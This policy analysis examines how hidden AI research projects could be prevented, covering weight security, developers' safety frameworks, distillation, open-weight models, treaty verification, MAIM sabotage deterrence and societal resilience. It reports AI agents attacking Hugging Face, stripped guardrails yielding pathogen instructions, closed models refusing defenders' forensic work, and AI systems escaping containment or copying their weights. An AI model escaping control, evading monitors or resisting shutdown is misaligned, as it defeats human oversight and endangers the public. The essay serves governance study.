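RAND, an American policy research organisation, has defined five levels of security for model weights. Each level describes the attackers that the protection should usually stop:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at once |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders, such as dishonest employees |
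| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state intelligence agencies |
| 5 | The most capable states, when they make the theft a top priority |

Level 3 would keep weights away from most private groups that might run a hidden project. It would not stop a major state from getting them, and major states can also hide the most chips.

Companies use this scale loosely. Google adopts RAND's goals for each level but not its lists of specific measures, which RAND offers as information, not as a standard. An outsider therefore can't use a checklist to verify a company's claim to have reached level 3.

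### What the leading developers promise

Version 3.1 of Google's framework has two thresholds for AI research. A model reaches the lower one if Google's use of it in AI development has resulted in "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates", and Google recommends security level 3 for such a model. A model reaches the higher one if it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" working on AI capabilities, at "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". Google recommends level 4 for that model, even though the extra security may slow Google's own work considerably.

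The framework also lets Google accept weaker security if it matches what other developers give similar models, or if Google judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". Google could therefore publish a research-capable model without breaking its own rules, provided it also considered the remaining risk of severe harm acceptable. Matching rivals' security makes some sense, because a thief who can't get into one company may steal an equally good model from another. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis from the research centre GovAI, welcomes the update but criticises its reliance on Google's internal judgement. It points out that Google doesn't explain who can block a release or what happens when its teams disagree.

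The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold that the company can reach in two ways. The first is for its models to become able to "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which means that the pace of AI progress has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to double, from its fastest sustained level before AI contributed much to research. Automation must also be a plausible cause of much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That is almost exactly the required doubling, but the estimate is too uncertain to show whether Anthropic has reached it.

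Beyond this threshold, Anthropic thinks a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even a team backed by a leading state could not use stolen weights to cause a catastrophe. That would probably take security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" (security level 4). Anthropic recommends this to the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following it alone. Its own plan is to fund ambitious security research, keep central logs of all critical AI development, have AI search them for threats, and publish risk reports that outsiders review. Some further commitments apply only if it is confident that its competitors are doing the same.

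According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic gave up that approach in February 2026, arguing that if careful companies pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets two levels of capability, High and Critical, for AI self-improvement, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a Critical model, it promises safeguards during development too, even if it plans no release. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its Astra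 model had come close to the Critical level for cyberattacks. The company's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to its computing costs.

OpenAI has also changed how it trains models since its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes cutting whole training clusters off from the internet and having its strongest models try to break out. The isolation is meant to contain the AI, but it should also make the weights harder for outsiders to steal.

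It is much less clear how secure any company's weights are. Google writes that its security may commonly exceed the recommended levels, but doesn't name the level it has reached. Anthropic treats protection against the best-resourced attackers as a research goal, which implies that it hasn't achieved this yet. Scher thinks corporate security is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), eleven of the twelve companies with published policies commit to protecting their weights, but these commitments are only evidence of what the companies intend.

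A California law gives these promises some legal force by requiring large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. But each company writes its own framework, including any exceptions.

OpenAI has since proposed a common standard. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders want companies to prove they have adequate safeguards before their models pass each agreed level of capability. Companies could then no longer excuse weaker safeguards by saying that rivals do less. OpenAI suggests basing the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, which matters a great deal for research. The proposal also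 leaves open who would enforce the levels.

### Defences against distillation

Even perfect security for a hosted model's weights would not stop customers from training another model on the answers they buy, which is called distillation. The company can make distillation harder by checking customers' identities, limiting how much each account can ask, hiding the model's written reasoning, and looking for groups of accounts that work through related questions.

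Limits on how much each account can use do little by themselves. Suppose a company allows each account a million tokens a day and someone wants 100 million tokens of answers to train a copy of the model. This takes 100 days with one account, but only one day with 100 accounts. The company has to detect that the same person or group controls the accounts. That is especially difficult when the aim is to copy the model's research skills, because honest customers also ask for thousands of pieces of code and analyses of experiments. The surest defence is not to sell access to the model, but then the public gets no benefit from it.

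Governments can also punish distillation after it happens. In July 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened Chinese companies with sanctions and the Entity List, a trade blacklist, if their distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* explains that sanctions could restrict Americans' dealings with a company, while the Entity List would mainly restrict its supply of American technology. Losing access to chips could slow the company's work on its next model, but the copied model would stay in circulation.

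A penalty also requires proof, which would have to come from access logs, payment records and the history of the training data. The accused company holds some of this evidence. When American officials accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3, several researchers doubted there was enough time between the two releases to do it on the alleged scale.

### Releasing models in stages

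Developers have options between keeping a model closed and publishing it for everyone. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes tiers of access, in which a model becomes more widely available as evidence of its safety improves. Most models could stay open. A riskier one might go only to vetted researchers, much as UK Biobank shares medical data, or researchers might use it in a controlled environment without getting the weights. The paper accepts that some future models may be too dangerous for any degree of openness.

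If a model is capable of AI research, giving researchers access to it in a controlled environment is much safer than letting vetted researchers download it. The researchers most likely to pass vetting are the ones who could use the model to build better AI, and each download creates another copy to guard.

A tiered system requires someone to test each model before its release. But a model that does poorly at AI research in the test may do much better after its users train it further and give it better tools. Scher writes that testers can't currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do. A cautious reviewer could leave a wide margin for later improvement, but would then block many harmless models.

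Another option is to make developers liable for harm done with models they publish, which would give them a reason to test carefully and buy insurance. Liability works best against a company with a known address and a lot of money. It is poorly suited to models that speed AI research, because the harm might come from a different model that someone else builds years later. A court would have to decide how much the original release contributed, and a hidden group would be unlikely to disclose how it had built its model.

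### Safeguards in open weights

Training a model to refuse harmful requests offers little protection once its weights are public, because anyone with a copy can cheaply undo that training. Özcan and her co-authors report that users can also weaken safeguards by accident, and that standard tests often miss the change. After someone removed the guardrails from a Chinese open model, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked it how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and it answered.

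Several techniques might make safeguards more durable. One trains the model to resist later tampering, another encrypts its parameters so that only people with a key can modify it, and a third tries to erase dangerous knowledge. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues described all three as early-stage and said it was uncertain whether erased knowledge would stay erased if someone deliberately retrained the model.

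In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) replies that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, through distillation or further training, and that this is no reason to omit safeguards. He is right that they are worth having against casual misuse. But a company that hosts a model can watch for attempts to remove them and close the user's account, while nobody can interrupt someone working on their own copy.

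Safeguards that stop models from helping with AI research would be harder to design than safeguards against making viruses. Code that trains an AI model looks much like other code, so a model that refused to write anything similar would be useless to many ordinary programmers. Scher suggests an agreement might limit code to 5 per cent of a model's training data and require the model to score low on tests of AI research. If a model has never learned to program well, a little extra training should be unlikely to turn it into a researcher. But developers would lose the ability to sell models that program well, which is one of the main things customers pay for.

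### Rules in Washington, Brussels and Beijing

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which developers may voluntarily give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a frontier model before its release. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. According to MacCarthy, the programme apparently excludes open-weight models. If so, it leaves out the models that cannot be recalled after release. In July officials discussed restricting Chinese open models, but they had not done so by the end of the month.

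The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of open models from two of its four main obligations for general-purpose AI. They don't have to produce technical documentation or provide information to companies that build on the model, but they must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. These exemptions don't apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, but models already on the market before August 2025 have another year to comply. A voluntary code for developers focuses mainly on precautions before release, because open models are so difficult to monitor afterwards.

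China's interim rules of 2023 cover both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues wrote in mid-2025 that the rules deal mainly with censorship, intellectual property and users' rights, and much less with dangerous abilities. Leading Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek favoured open release at that time, but observers wondered whether the government might later restrict it to keep strategic technology at home.

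If even one government allowed the release of a research-capable model, people everywhere could download it, despite strict rules elsewhere.

### The case for open models

On 24 July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an industry letter asking the US government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". Twenty-five companies and organisations had signed it, including Microsoft, Meta and IBM. Within days the letter had 77 signatories, among them OpenAI and Google, both known mainly for their closed models. Anthropic and Amazon did not sign.

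The signatories argue that open models let small companies compete and keep customers from being locked into one supplier, and that defenders need the same tools as attackers. For example, OpenAI's agents had just attacked Hugging Face, and leading closed American models refused to process the forensic data because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face instead used a Chinese open model to help contain the attack. With only closed models available, it would have depended on another company's safety filter during the emergency.

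James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, argues in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) that if a few companies control the best models, they decide who gets access, at what price, and whose values the models reflect. He cites the order that took Anthropic's models offline in June as evidence that governments can use access to bargain with each other. Closed systems can also fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect.

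Landay thinks open weights are not enough, because researchers also need the training data and code to find out why a model behaves as it does. He points out that the transformer and other major advances came from published research that others could examine and build on. Publishing the weights, data and code together would help outside scientists much more than publishing weights alone, but it would also help a hidden group more, by showing it how to make the next model.

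Many of the letter's signatories have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips used to run open models, and Meta publishes such models. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which sells closed models, replied that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He proposed safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, along with tighter chip exports and action against large-scale distillation. He also rejected the claim that openness reliably favours defenders.

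In a 2023 policy brief, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and colleagues compared open releases with closed models and existing technology such as web search, and found limited evidence that open releases add danger. For AI research, the added danger depends heavily on what is already public, because the first open model good enough to speed up a hidden project could add a lot of risk, while the tenth would add little. This supports leaving ordinary open models alone and concentrating on the few that would be the first of their kind. But even a restriction this narrow would limit honest researchers' and small companies' access to exceptionally useful models.

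Another objection is that a ban would stop only law-abiding users. MacCarthy answers that governments ban guns and child pornography even though criminals still obtain them, and that an American ban would reach websites like Hugging Face and the big cloud companies. That would make a banned model inconvenient and unattractive to most businesses. He overstates the ban's reach when he suggests that bad actors would have to use those services, because a group with its own chips needs only one copy of the model, which it could get anywhere. MacCarthy considers foreign jurisdictions the main enforcement problem and proposes cooperation with China. He thinks the United States would have more leverage if it required safety reviews for any model sold there, open or closed.

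### Verifying limits on research

The draft treaty restricts both chips and research into better methods. Scher examines how inspectors could verify compliance but does not settle which research to ban. He lists 28 measures: eight against covert projects, twelve for organisations that declare themselves, five for monitored chips, and three to stop models and methods from spreading.

He expects intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to be the most useful in finding covert projects. Financial rewards can help. For example, the American programme for reporting securities violations offers informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also run sting operations against people willing to join or supply a secret project. He also lists lie detectors, although scientists have not established that they are reliable for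 screening.

Known laboratories are easier to supervise. Inspectors could work there permanently, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. AI systems could check the laboratories' code and experiment records for banned work and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. Somebody would still have to verify that the laboratories submitted all their code and that the AI systems were competent and hard to fool.

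One of Scher's most useful proposals applies when a group develops a new method on a small secret cluster and then wants to use it in a much larger training run. If all large clusters are monitored, inspectors can examine the code of every run and ask where an unfamiliar method came from. The group then has to disguise the method or do without a large cluster. Inspectors could also test declared models for improvements that approved research doesn't explain.

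Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, which makes these measures easier to enforce. Most people also avoid work that could send them to prison, and investors avoid funding it. Scher informally guesses that a ban would cut the effort spent on frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If 30,000 people do such work now, that would leave the equivalent of 300 to 3,000.

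Research agents would change this calculation. On the earlier assumptions, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could run about 3,100 agents. They could not do the work of 3,100 good researchers today, but they might in time. Criminal penalties would deter the few people in charge of the cluster but would not affect the agents. Interviews, staff declarations and workplace monitoring would also become less useful.

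The research would still need compute. Scher sees an advantage for inspectors when it runs on declared chips, because governments can monitor AI systems much more closely than people without raising the same moral and legal objections. AI systems have no private lives, although the people who instruct them do. Scher warns that governments could misuse surveillance of human researchers for political repression or to suppress legitimate science.

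### Secrecy and free speech in the United States

Scientists have sometimes restricted dangerous research themselves. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and others withheld papers that might have helped Germany build an atomic bomb. Probably the most important paper showed that graphite would make an excellent moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that a reactor's chain reaction can continue. German scientists made an error in measuring graphite, turned to heavy water and never obtained enough of it. Keeping one result secret may have delayed them by years. A secret AI method might be equally valuable, but AI agents that can run thousands of small experiments would be more likely to rediscover it.

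An American law that compelled such secrecy would have to satisfy the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that classifying AI research would be a prior restraint, meaning a government ban on speech before it is published. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, so the government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

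In 1971 the US government tried to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, but failed to justify a ban. In 1979 a district court did forbid *The Progressive*, a magazine, to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar material, so no higher court decided the question. The district court had evidence of what hydrogen bombs do. Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for a ban based on a speculative danger, even an existential one.

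Weights probably have less protection as speech than research does. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program, and a district court agreed that source code could be speech. On appeal, the judges did not extend this to object code, which instructs a machine rather than a person. Mark and Scher think weights resemble object code, because people don't use billions of numbers to exchange ideas. But engineers write, read and discuss the training methods behind the weights, so courts would probably protect those methods as speech.

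A licensing system for model releases would therefore have better prospects in court than secrecy for research papers. Even if the courts treated a release as speech, they could accept licensing that had clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review, and that required the government to justify each refusal. Courts have also allowed limits on speech for national security without proof of an imminent attack. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution. Mark and Scher, who favour both licensing and classification, add that either would require a new law from Congress, and that normal rule-making may be too slow for AI.

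The US government is thus more likely to gain the power to stop a company from publishing a model than to stop a professor from publishing a better training method. That leaves a gap in any halt, because a hidden group may be able to make progress with just an open model and a published method.

### Before and after publication

Once one research-capable model is public, these controls have much less to protect:

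| Control | Before such a model is public | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Security for weights | Can stop most thieves, though perhaps not a major state | Protects only better models that are still secret |
| Defences against distillation | Can slow the copying of a hosted model's skills | Protect only what hosted models do better than the public one |
| Release rules | Can prevent publication wherever they apply | Can remove the model from major websites, clouds and products |
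| Supervision of researchers | Covers most people able to advance the frontier | Still deters people, but misses agents on hidden chips |
| Checks on declared chips | Can find banned experiments and unfamiliar methods | Can also find agents doing AI research, but only on those chips |

Controls applied after a model is published also intrude more on ordinary users, because the government has to monitor how people use a model they are legally allowed to have, or ban possession and search for copies. Before publication, it can focus on a few companies and their staff.

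The remaining controls can achieve more the further the public model trails the best secret one. If the companies' secret models are much better, securing them can still deny hidden groups several months or more of progress. In a halt, this benefit would last as long as the companies kept the weights from leaking. They would have to guard the weights for years while earning little or nothing from them.

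## Coercing those who refuse, and preparing for failure

If the authorities find a company running a forbidden AI project, they can seize its chips and prosecute its directors. If a state refuses to stop, it still controls its own police and courts, so other states have to win it over, cut off its supplies or attack it. None of this works against a project that nobody has found. The only protection against such a project is to limit the harm it could do if it succeeded.

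### From inducements to force

The mildest approach is to reward compliance. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, coalition members can buy new chips and outsiders usually can't. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay on deterrence between AI powers, suggests combining threats with inducements and credible promises to share the benefits of AI, but leaves the details to later research. Such offers should appeal to a government that wants AI for medicine and economic growth, but much less to one that wants military superiority or fears that a rival will gain it.

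Sanctions on trade or banking penalize refusal, but they work slowly, and a state that already has chips, electricity and a good open model needs little from abroad to continue. Denying it chips affects its AI work more directly. IFP estimates that the United States has a 50- to 100-fold advantage over China in producing AI computing power, but only about a tenfold advantage in usable computing power. It attributes the smaller gap to approved sales, smuggling, chips that foundries may be making for Chinese front companies, and cloud services. The White House has asserted that Moonshot used the cloud to train Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand.

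In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) propose that the United States give up on AI treaties and instead deny AI hardware, software and expertise to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. They argue that American courts would enforce an AI treaty at home while China's rulers ignored it. They cite Soviet breaches of nuclear agreements and German violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which the other signatories knew about but did not seriously punish. But those signatories lacked the will to act, and export controls require that will too. Dodge and Hochberg also claim that computing hours and model weights can't be inspected. Yet they want controls on chips already in circulation, which officials could enforce only by tracking those chips, much as a treaty's inspectors would.

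Denying chips to a project mostly affects its future purchases. To stop a project that already has its chips, another state would have to disable them. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, wrote in *TIME* that countries enforcing a moratorium should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". An airstrike on a nuclear power could start a far larger war, so proposals for using force usually aim for a threat strong enough to make the attack unnecessary.

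### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known proposal of this kind is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). It is named after mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that a nuclear power will not attack another that can destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state threatens to wreck a rival's AI project before it is finished, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence.

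The reasoning starts from the premise that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others. Its rivals know this and can't rely on its promises, so they would rather sabotage the project than wait. Every state therefore expects to lose any project that looks like a bid for dominance, and has a reason not to begin one. If a state begins one anyway, its rivals respond in stages:

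1. Spies find out what the project is doing and where it is vulnerable.
2. Insiders or hackers covertly disrupt its training runs.
3. Hackers openly attack its data centres or the systems that supply them.
4. Armed forces destroy the data centres.
5. The rivals threaten or attack targets unrelated to AI.

Each stage gives the state a chance to back down. To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to say in advance what they would respond to, build data centres away from cities, and develop inspections that can tell dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They also suggest joint off-switches.

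In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford summarizes the opening premise as the claim that superintelligence leads to world domination. He and Oscar Delaney question this because the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that fully automated research could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. Even if they are right, the threat of sabotage works only if states can see a rival's progress, damage something the project needs, and convince the rival that continuing would be worse than stopping.

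**Visible progress.** Hendrycks's example of a red line, the point at which rivals would act, is a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He expects this research to go on for months before it produces superintelligence, long enough for rivals to notice and disrupt it. Jason Ross Arnold points out in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips and data centres reveal only part of a country's progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model, whose performance it attributed partly to better algorithms. The United States might attack China for stockpiling chips that were meant for a national cloud service, or miss a new model design and do nothing.

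MIRI adds that automation advances gradually. A rival watching Claude take over more of Anthropic's research during 2026 would have struggled to say when this became a reason to attack. MIRI also finds the argument for inspections circular, because a state needs inspections to see whether its rival has crossed the line, but is supposed to get them by threatening to attack if the rival crosses it.

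Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a red line can deter even if it is vague. American generals have indicated that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But an attack on the grid is rare and obvious, while every AI developer automates a little more of its research each month.

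Frontier AI projects can be attacked. Their data centres are hard to hide or bury, and Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most laboratories as remarkably lax. But MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project rather than defeat it, because developers monitor training closely and can return to an earlier saved version. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the few simulation games MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and both carried on more slowly.

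*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also finds it implausible that deterrence would permanently halt progress. It warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

**A credible threat.** Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state that gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. It might as well keep going and hope the sabotage fails. A simple calculation shows how much depends on the success rate. Let *G* be the gain from succeeding, *q* the chance that sabotage stops the project, and *C* the extra cost of trying and failing, compared with stopping voluntarily. The threat deters a state that weighs average gains and losses only if

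*q* × *C* > (1 − *q*) × *G*

*C* has to be more than a ninth of *G* if sabotage works nine times in ten, and more than all of *G* if it works half the time. When the prize is world dominance, the wasted investment alone is unlikely to be enough, so the threat has to include punishment beyond the AI project. MIRI reaches the same conclusion without the arithmetic and considers such punishment much more likely to end in uncontrolled escalation. It allows that less might deter cautious leaders.

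Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the policy would be useful even against a rival determined to continue. The rival would have to spend resources on protecting its project from attack that could have gone into research, and it would reveal its intentions by ignoring repeated warnings. This is a more modest claim than deterrence, but it fits their aim of holding off dangerous projects for some years while states build a system of inspections.

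### Projects that are small, scattered or stateless

Deterrence was designed for two governments with enormous data centres. A project with 1,000 chips gives a foreign intelligence service little to watch, and it may progress too slowly to cause alarm until it has a result.

Attacking a project may not be worthwhile even after someone finds it. If a hundred groups each run a copy of the same open model on sixteen chips, destroying one cluster leaves ninety-nine, and no attack can destroy the published weights. A missile aimed at a rented office in a neutral country would kill the neighbours and be an act of war against a government that may have known nothing. If the host country cooperated, police could stop the project far better than a missile could.

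A saboteur also has to know whose project to threaten. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that sabotage can deter even if the victim never learns who did it, but the saboteur can't warn an anonymous group. Other states could threaten the host government instead, which would help only if that government could find the group. If the project belongs to an AI system that has escaped its developer, there may be no one to negotiate with. Threatening large projects could even make the problem worse by giving a determined state a reason to scatter its chips.

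Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect deterrence to stop terrorists and other rogue actors, so for these actors they propose nonproliferation, which means tracking AI chips, protecting model weights from theft and building safeguards into models. They compare controlling chips to controlling fissile material and the ingredients of chemical weapons. They accept that nonproliferation only gives society time to become more resilient. They suggest that AI could help with verification if AI development comes to need fewer chips and becomes less centralised. Arnold objects that such tools don't exist yet and may arrive too late.

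MIRI would draw the red lines much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Such lines are easier to monitor, and enforcing them would limit how many chips could later be scattered. But they would also delay the benefits of advanced AI and do nothing about chips that have already disappeared.

### Uranium, chemicals, pathogens and chips

The comparison with weapons of mass destruction is useful on one point, how scarce and detectable the controlled item is.

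| Controlled item | Scarcity | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium and plutonium | Few plants can make them | The plants are conspicuous, and inspectors can measure and seal the material |
| Ingredients of chemical weapons | Ordinary industry makes and uses many of them | Inspectors can check declared factories but may miss small diversions |
| Pathogens | Many occur in nature, and a small sample can be grown into more | A vial is easy to hide, and the equipment is common |
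| Advanced AI chips | Few factories make them, but millions are in use | Large clusters are visible, small ones hardly at all |
| Model weights | A copy costs almost nothing | A file on a disconnected drive gives no sign of its presence |

AI chips are most like uranium, and model weights are most like pathogens. The precedent for controlling pathogens is poor. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years after joining it.

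During a long halt, better algorithms would also force chip inspectors to look for smaller and smaller quantities. Uranium inspectors don't have this problem, because physics keeps the amount needed for a bomb roughly constant. The International Atomic Energy Agency puts that amount at about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. If a research-capable model became public and a few chips were enough to make dangerous progress with it, controlling AI would become more like controlling disease, which requires vaccines and hospitals as well as secure laboratories.

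### Using the time before capabilities spread

Helen Toner makes the general case for this kind of preparation in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). She argues that the cost of reaching any given level of AI capability falls quickly, so efforts to stop its spread require ever more intrusive controls and eventually fail. But the most advanced developers usually reach a new capability before everyone else. Toner calls this interval an "adaptation buffer" and wants governments to use it to prepare.

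*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, sorts the preparations into those that avoid a harmful use of AI, those that defend against it and those that remedy the damage. For a cyberattack on a hospital, these could be criminal penalties, prompt software updates and paper records that let doctors keep working. None requires control over the model, so they protect against a hidden group as well as a known company. Bernardi and colleagues expect them to become more important as more developers can build dangerous models.

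In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nonproliferation is fragile because it works only if nobody evades it, and the falling cost of training lets more people try. Nonproliferation may also concentrate AI in a few companies, so that one flaw or break-in affects everyone who uses their models. They prefer many overlapping defences that don't all fail together. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, which leaves much more time to adapt than most supporters of a halt assume.

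Any buffer could be short. IFP estimates that Chinese and open-weight models are around eight months behind the frontier, while Epoch AI estimates about four. IFP expected Chinese organisations to be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026. It also estimates that AI's cyber capabilities double about every five months. At that rate, defenders with an eight-month lead have models about three times as capable as the attackers', or 1.7 times with a four-month lead. That is a real advantage if defenders use it to find and fix weaknesses. IFP suggests having AI search open-source code for flaws and translate hundreds of millions of lines into a programming language that prevents whole classes of flaws.

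Biology is less favourable to defenders. IFP argues that attackers mainly lack knowledge, which AI can supply, while defenders need factories and time to make vaccines, masks and air-cleaning equipment. Governments therefore need to start before they know whether the threat is real. IFP recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and spending $80 million a year on an early-warning system that monitors wastewater and travellers for new pathogens.

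Two RAND essays apply the idea of resilience to rivalry between states. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on developments that stabilised the Cold War and proposes deterring AI-fuelled conflict by making a country's AI industry and infrastructure more resilient. A country that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack to prevent it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) offers mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

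Supporters of a halt reply that this assumes people can recognise the threat and prepare for it. A hospital can install an update once somebody knows about the flaw. But if each model capable of AI research is followed by a better one within weeks, attackers could move through several generations of models while defenders are still building a factory. Unlike a virus, an AI system that escapes control could also deliberately study the defences and look for ways around them. IFP itself warns that models may soon be able to copy their weights to private cloud servers and run for months with no reliable way to shut them down.

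The faster a hidden project can move, the more this reply weakens the case for resilience. Defenders would have years if lack of compute keeps the project slow, as Narayanan and Kapoor's general view would suggest, but perhaps only weeks if its research accelerates sharply. A halt could also erode Toner's buffer, which relies on defenders having better models than attackers. If everyone else stopped developing new models and a hidden group didn't, the defenders' advantage would shrink and might eventually disappear.

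### Pacing under conditions

IFP proposed a middle course in August 2026, in response to a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development. IFP thought "pace" could mean anything from safety tests to a complete stop, so it proposed a conditional definition. Governments would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds, such as an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption. If a model crossed a threshold, companies would have incentives to move staff and chips from the risky research to safety work, better defences or useful products.

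Under this definition, AI could still improve much faster than it does today. IFP doesn't claim that the conditions for pacing have been met, and it limits its 23 recommendations to measures that:

- target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm;
- don't slow the spread of existing AI, and ideally speed it up;
- cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated research proves harmless;
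- don't put careful companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- don't create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

Conditional pacing needs better verification technology. Without it, IFP writes, governments that wanted a reliable agreement today would need large-scale inspections or would have to shut data centres down, so pacing could amount to pausing. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on the technology. IFP wants industry and government to give competing teams small clusters and have them sign mock agreements on how to use them. A team would win prizes for breaking an agreement without being caught or for proving that another team had broken one. The contest should expose weak methods early, though the teams could not match the skill of a major state's intelligence services. IFP also concedes that some promises may be impossible to verify, such as a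 company's promise to use a certain kind of training only to make its models safer.

The proposal also relies on a longer American lead over China. IFP thinks tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment would add several months to the current lead of about eight months, and it cites an industry estimate that preventing distillation would add about seven more. In the best case, the lead could exceed two years. American companies could then spend more time on safety without falling behind, and the government would have more leverage in negotiations.

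Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that AI leads don't last, citing a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. This may exaggerate how fast China caught up, since benchmark gaps can shrink as both sides approach the top score. But IFP agrees that dangerous capabilities will eventually spread widely. It estimates that the efficiency of training compute may be rising at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a training job that needed 100,000 chips would need only 1,000 two years later. A two-year lead would therefore be valuable mainly for what governments did with it.

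Slower progress in China would also delay many of the open models that hidden groups might use, because Chinese companies publish several of the best. But a single American release of an equally capable open model would cancel that benefit. Pacing applies to developers the government knows about, and IFP offers no way to find every small hidden project.

### Who watches the searchers

An authority able to find and stop AI work anywhere in the world would need access to chip records, data centres, computer logs and perhaps private homes. A government could use the same access to watch journalists or opponents, and a company with influence over the authority could use it against competitors. If a single global body held these powers, people it abused would have nowhere to escape to. The danger is greater than that of an emergency shutdown order because the searches would never end.

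Supporters of controls reply that the authorities can monitor chips without monitoring people, and that the draft treaty leaves small clusters and ordinary computers alone. They add that inspectors can learn less than in a traditional inspection. IFP describes a trusted AI system that would examine a company's confidential records, report only whether the company had broken an agreement, and then erase its memory. Finally, supporters argue that power can become concentrated even without controls. IFP warns that a company whose internal models were far better than anyone else's could gain great economic power or an advantage in hacking and persuasion.

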